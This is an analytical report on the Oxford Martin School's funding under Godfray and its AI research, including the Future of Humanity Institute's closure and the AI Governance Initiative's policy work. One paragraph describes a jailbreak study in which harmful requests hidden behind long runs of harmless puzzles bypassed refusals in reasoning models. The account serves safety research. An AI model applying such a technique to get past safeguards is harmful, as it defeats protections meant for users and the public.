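Environmental programmes made up more than a third of those announced under Godfray, compared with four of 12, or a third, in a rough count from the years before he arrived. The difference gives little reason to think that he favoured his own interests. The Oxford Times reported that six teams had won £6.4 million from 330 applications in the 2012 round, and only one of them, on the stewardship of resources, was clearly environmental. Two of the three programmes announced by the Oxford Martin School (2015) were environmental, on renewable energy and the oceans. The Oxford Martin School (2016) added one on the illegal wildlife trade, and the two in the Oxford Martin School's *New research aims to unlock power of big data and open innovation* (2017) were both medical.

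The list for those years is probably incomplete, but the difference from 11 out of 29 under Godfray is too small to mean much. If each award had a one-in-three chance of going to an environmental programme, about ten of 29 would do so on average, and 11 would not be unusual.

Environmental programmes won eight of the 18 places in the rounds up to 2023, when the school was setting themes, and three of the 11 since it stopped. Health programmes won four places and then five, although fewer were available in the later rounds. The themes may therefore have helped Godfray's field, especially the sustainability theme of his first call, though he may not have chosen the themes himself.

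None of the eight rounds funded a programme devoted to food, the part of the field closest to Godfray. The nearest are the 2026 projects on hydrogen, which is used to make fertiliser, and on antifungals, which could protect crops as well as patients. The May 2025 list included two food programmes, as many as on AI. One was Godfray's own, which dates from Goldin's time and has lasted far longer than an ordinary grant. Other programmes, including the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing, have lasted as long, but their leaders do not also run the school. The school does not appear to have published how much it gives his programme or who reviews it.

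The 38% is also difficult to interpret because the bids are confidential. Environmental researchers would have been less successful than other applicants if they submitted half of all the bids, but more successful if they submitted a quarter.

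## The school's work on artificial intelligence

Far fewer of the new programmes were on AI than on the environment, but the school had been funding work on AI since long before Godfray became director. Some of that work was famous by 2018, and some of the people who did it now help run the school's programme on AI governance.

### What Godfray inherited

In 2005 Nick Bostrom used money from James Martin's gift to found the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Martin took a special interest in it and spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford. AI became one of the institute's main subjects around 2011. Bostrom was then writing a book on existential risk, and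 its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

The school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million from 2012 to 2014 through Bostrom's programme on the impacts of future technology. By Sandberg's figures, the school supplied 60% of the institute's money up to 2016. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding. The school therefore stopped funding FHI directly about six years before Godfray became director, and indirectly about four years before. It now lists both FHI and the future technology programme as former programmes, but doesn't say when it reclassified them.

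The future technology programme also produced the school's best-known study of AI. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Maike Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do. They and a group of AI researchers first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was automatable. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, using US government data on each job, such as how much it depended on dexterity, creativity and social skill. The model estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with more than a 70% chance of being automatable.

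Many people took this to mean that almost half of all jobs would disappear. The Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* explains that the estimate was about what the technology could do, not how many jobs would be lost or when. A restaurant may keep its cooks for decades after a machine could replace them if the machine costs more. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne revised their view. According to the school, they thought generative AI had widened the range of work open to automation, but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. If they are right, skilled workers may face a greater threat from less skilled people using chatbots than from machines working alone.

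The study led to a programme on technology and employment, which began in January 2015 with support from the bank Citi and was later renamed the Future of Work. White House economists combined Frey and Osborne's estimates with wage data and found that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. The programme outlasted several others from Goldin's time, and its directors were still giving evidence to parliamentary committees in 2026.

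### The end of FHI

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which continued to house it after the school's funding ran out. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with AI risk among its priorities, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the 2018 grant went unspent. The largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

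In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg goes further, describing a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. One of the institute's administrators counted 308 emails spent on getting a single small grant into its account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history from November 2024, Tom Ough found that some of FHI's own people thought it shared the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scheme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and in his letter criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to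 give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. According to Bostrom, officials told him that the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the decision had nothing to do with an old email of his about race, over which the university had suspended and then cleared him in 2023.

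Neither Ough nor FHI's statement describes Godfray or the school as having any part in the closure. The school had no formal responsibility for FHI by then. At least one of FHI's senior people, the philosopher Toby Ord, moved to the school, where he now works on AI governance.

### The AI Governance Initiative

The school announced its AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) on 4 September 2023, seven months before the Future of Humanity Institute closed. "Dramatic recent advances in AI are challenging our existing governance mechanisms," Godfray said in the announcement. He made a similar case in the same sentence for the other two new programmes, on metals and climate policy, so the statement isn't evidence that he favoured AIGI over them. Bids for that round of programmes had been due two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

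AIGI's two directors are Robert Trager and Osborne, Frey's co-author. Trager is a political scientist who came to Oxford from the University of California, Los Angeles, and studies how states deal with new technologies. He also leads work on international governance at GovAI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. The two directors and Ord connect AIGI to much of the older Oxford work on AI.

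In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a technical AI governance programme within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. Technical AI governance is the engineering that makes rules on AI workable, such as ways to test a model or to prove what it was trained on. The grant pays for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The team planned to support four to eight new doctoral students a year in engineering and computer science, according to the *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). Seven started that autumn.

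Some of this research finds weaknesses in existing safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes an attack on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The researchers hid harmful requests behind long runs of harmless puzzles. The attack worked 94% to 100% of the time on four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. This result undercuts developers' hope that more reasoning would make models better at refusing such requests.

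### Checking an agreement on AI

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), AIGI's most ambitious report, examines which AI treaties states could verify. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that limits AI if they cannot tell whether the other side is cheating. The researchers deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, for instance, that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work.

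Harack and colleagues argue that whether states can verify an AI agreement depends on the kind of agreement. States could already check a deal to pool resources, such as a joint laboratory, because shared institutions normally show their members how they use the money. States could also verify a transfer of AI chips today, provided the sender accepted the risk that the recipient would misuse them. States cannot yet verify rules about what goes on inside data centres, but Harack and colleagues think this would be possible after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check, partly because armies do not want rivals examining their equipment.

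The data centre scheme is meant to let a country prove it followed the rules without giving away its secrets. Special hardware records a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The country later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, run the other side's tests and release only the results. The tests can also stay secret, which makes it harder to train a model just to pass them.

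Writing in *AI Verification* in April 2026, Harack (2026) described a small demonstration of one part of this idea. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from each. They used confidential computing, a commercial technology that shields data while a chip processes it. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for checks on commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. He does not say that his report led to the demonstration, and no government appears to have adopted the full scheme.

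### Access to advanced AI

A second group of publications addresses the concern that most countries will have no advanced AI of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 authors, including seven from AIGI, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A mid-sized country can buy foreign systems and risk losing access, or avoid them and fall behind. The memo proposes that such countries share computers, researchers and data to build leading models together, as European countries built Airbus.

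The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share a cost that none could afford alone. But Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The EU commitments they count on total a little over €20 billion, spread over many sites, and they accept that the partners would probably need to invest significantly more. They also write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

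AIGI researchers took the argument to Parliament in July 2026, telling MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing power but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% (Oxford Martin School, 2026). Foreign companies run most of the rest through their own management software. Amro Awad, an engineer on the team, warned that servers in Britain "could become unusable" if those companies or their governments cut off access. The team asked for British control of the computers needed for critical national functions, and for a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

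The warning followed a US government decision in June 2026 to require licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic disabled the models because it could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, according to the University of Surrey. The day after the Oxford briefing, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report warning that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology. Computer Weekly reported that the committee had used the Anthropic case to make the point. The Oxford Martin School wrote that the committee's conclusions "closely echo" its research, but a briefing given one day earlier can hardly have shaped them.

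The University of Surrey's researchers proposed a cheaper response to the same events. They wanted Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and to invest only in AI that a mid-sized country could afford, especially in training people. Their plan could start sooner, but Britain would still depend on foreign governments honouring those guarantees.

### Standards and summits

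AIGI has probably had its most direct effect on standards. Marta Ziosi, who leads its work on best practice, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the code by November 2025, according to AIGI's newsletter. Many other people worked on the code, and the newsletter does not include details of Ziosi's contributions.

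The team also advises on international meetings. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, thanked Trager and his colleagues for "invaluable" help with its AI Governance Dialogue. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Henry de Zoete, a senior adviser to AIGI who had earlier advised the British prime minister on AI, called for a summit every six months, but the next one, in Delhi, was not until 2026. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the summits had since grown in scale and drawn in more countries.

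The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) claims that AIGI's research informs policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States. It does not name a law or treaty that changed as a result of the research, though the claim may well be true.

### The other technology programmes

The AI Threat Detection programme, which the cybersecurity professor Sadie Creese has led since 2024, deals with attacks on AI systems. Many researchers try to prevent such attacks, but according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection*, no specific methods existed for detecting successful ones. The team plans a tool that constantly monitors an AI system for signs of tampering, and a database of attacks to test it on. The work also matters for governance, because companies can't report attacks they haven't detected.

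The other two programmes are less closely related to AI governance. Ethical Web and Data Architectures works on ways to give people more control over their personal data online, and Forecasting Technological Change is only partly about AI.

### How large a turn?

Only one of the 29 programmes announced since 2019 is mainly about AI governance, but AIGI looks much bigger when measured by funding. Open Philanthropy's grant is more than four times the £1 million that the school will usually pay for a whole programme, and comes to about £1 million a year. It is less than half of what the Agile Initiative received for environmental research. The size of the grant reflects the donor's priorities more than the school's, and the school does not appear to have published how much of its own money AIGI received.

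The school had already supported work on AI when Godfray became director. It had paid for Bostrom's work from 2005 and had made AI a theme of its most recent funding call. The emphasis on rules and treaties is new. FHI had begun a programme on AI governance in 2017, but the school had stopped funding FHI by then.

AIGI is a hard case for additionality, the school's test of why it and not another funder should pay, because a donor has now shown that it will give several times as much as the school. But the school's support came 18 months before the donor's. The school also asks applicants how their work will continue after its grant ends, so by its own standards a large outside grant is a success.

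The reply is good but incomplete. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI research at Oxford since 2017, so in 2023 the founders of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) could have named another likely donor. *International AI Governance*, a list of AIGI's publications, begins with items from July 2023 and the day of the announcement, so some of the work was under way before the programme officially existed. But the Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds that it could not spend because its faculty would not let it hire. In 2023, AI governance at Oxford may have needed a department willing to house it more than money, and the school could offer both. If so, AIGI passed the test in 2023, but it would find the test much harder to pass again if it applied for a second grant.

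The grant could also affect AIGI's independence. Open Philanthropy made it under its programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and a donor with that concern might steer researchers toward studying catastrophic risks and away from more ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about loans or benefits. Nobody appears to have publicly accused AIGI of letting its donor steer its research, and neither the school nor Godfray appears to have addressed the concern.

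There is some evidence against it. Osborne was worried about catastrophe well before the grant. In evidence to MPs in January 2023, he and a colleague, Michael Cohen, warned that AI could "kill everyone", according to *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* in the student newspaper Cherwell. AIGI has also published on digital rights and on unequal access to AI agents. And it would be odd for a donor worried about AI risk to want the planned multinational AI developer, since it would add another competitor to the race.

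AIGI also has ties to industry, including a visiting fellow, Joslyn Barnhart, who works at Google DeepMind. Even so, two of its leaders argued in *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) that nobody can yet measure whether humans are losing control of AI, and that better measurements would help to restrain both the technology and the firms that own it.

Donors can influence research without giving instructions, by choosing people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy's grant runs until about 2029. If AIGI hopes to renew it, its researchers have a reason to keep working on the risks that interest the donor, even if nobody asks them to.
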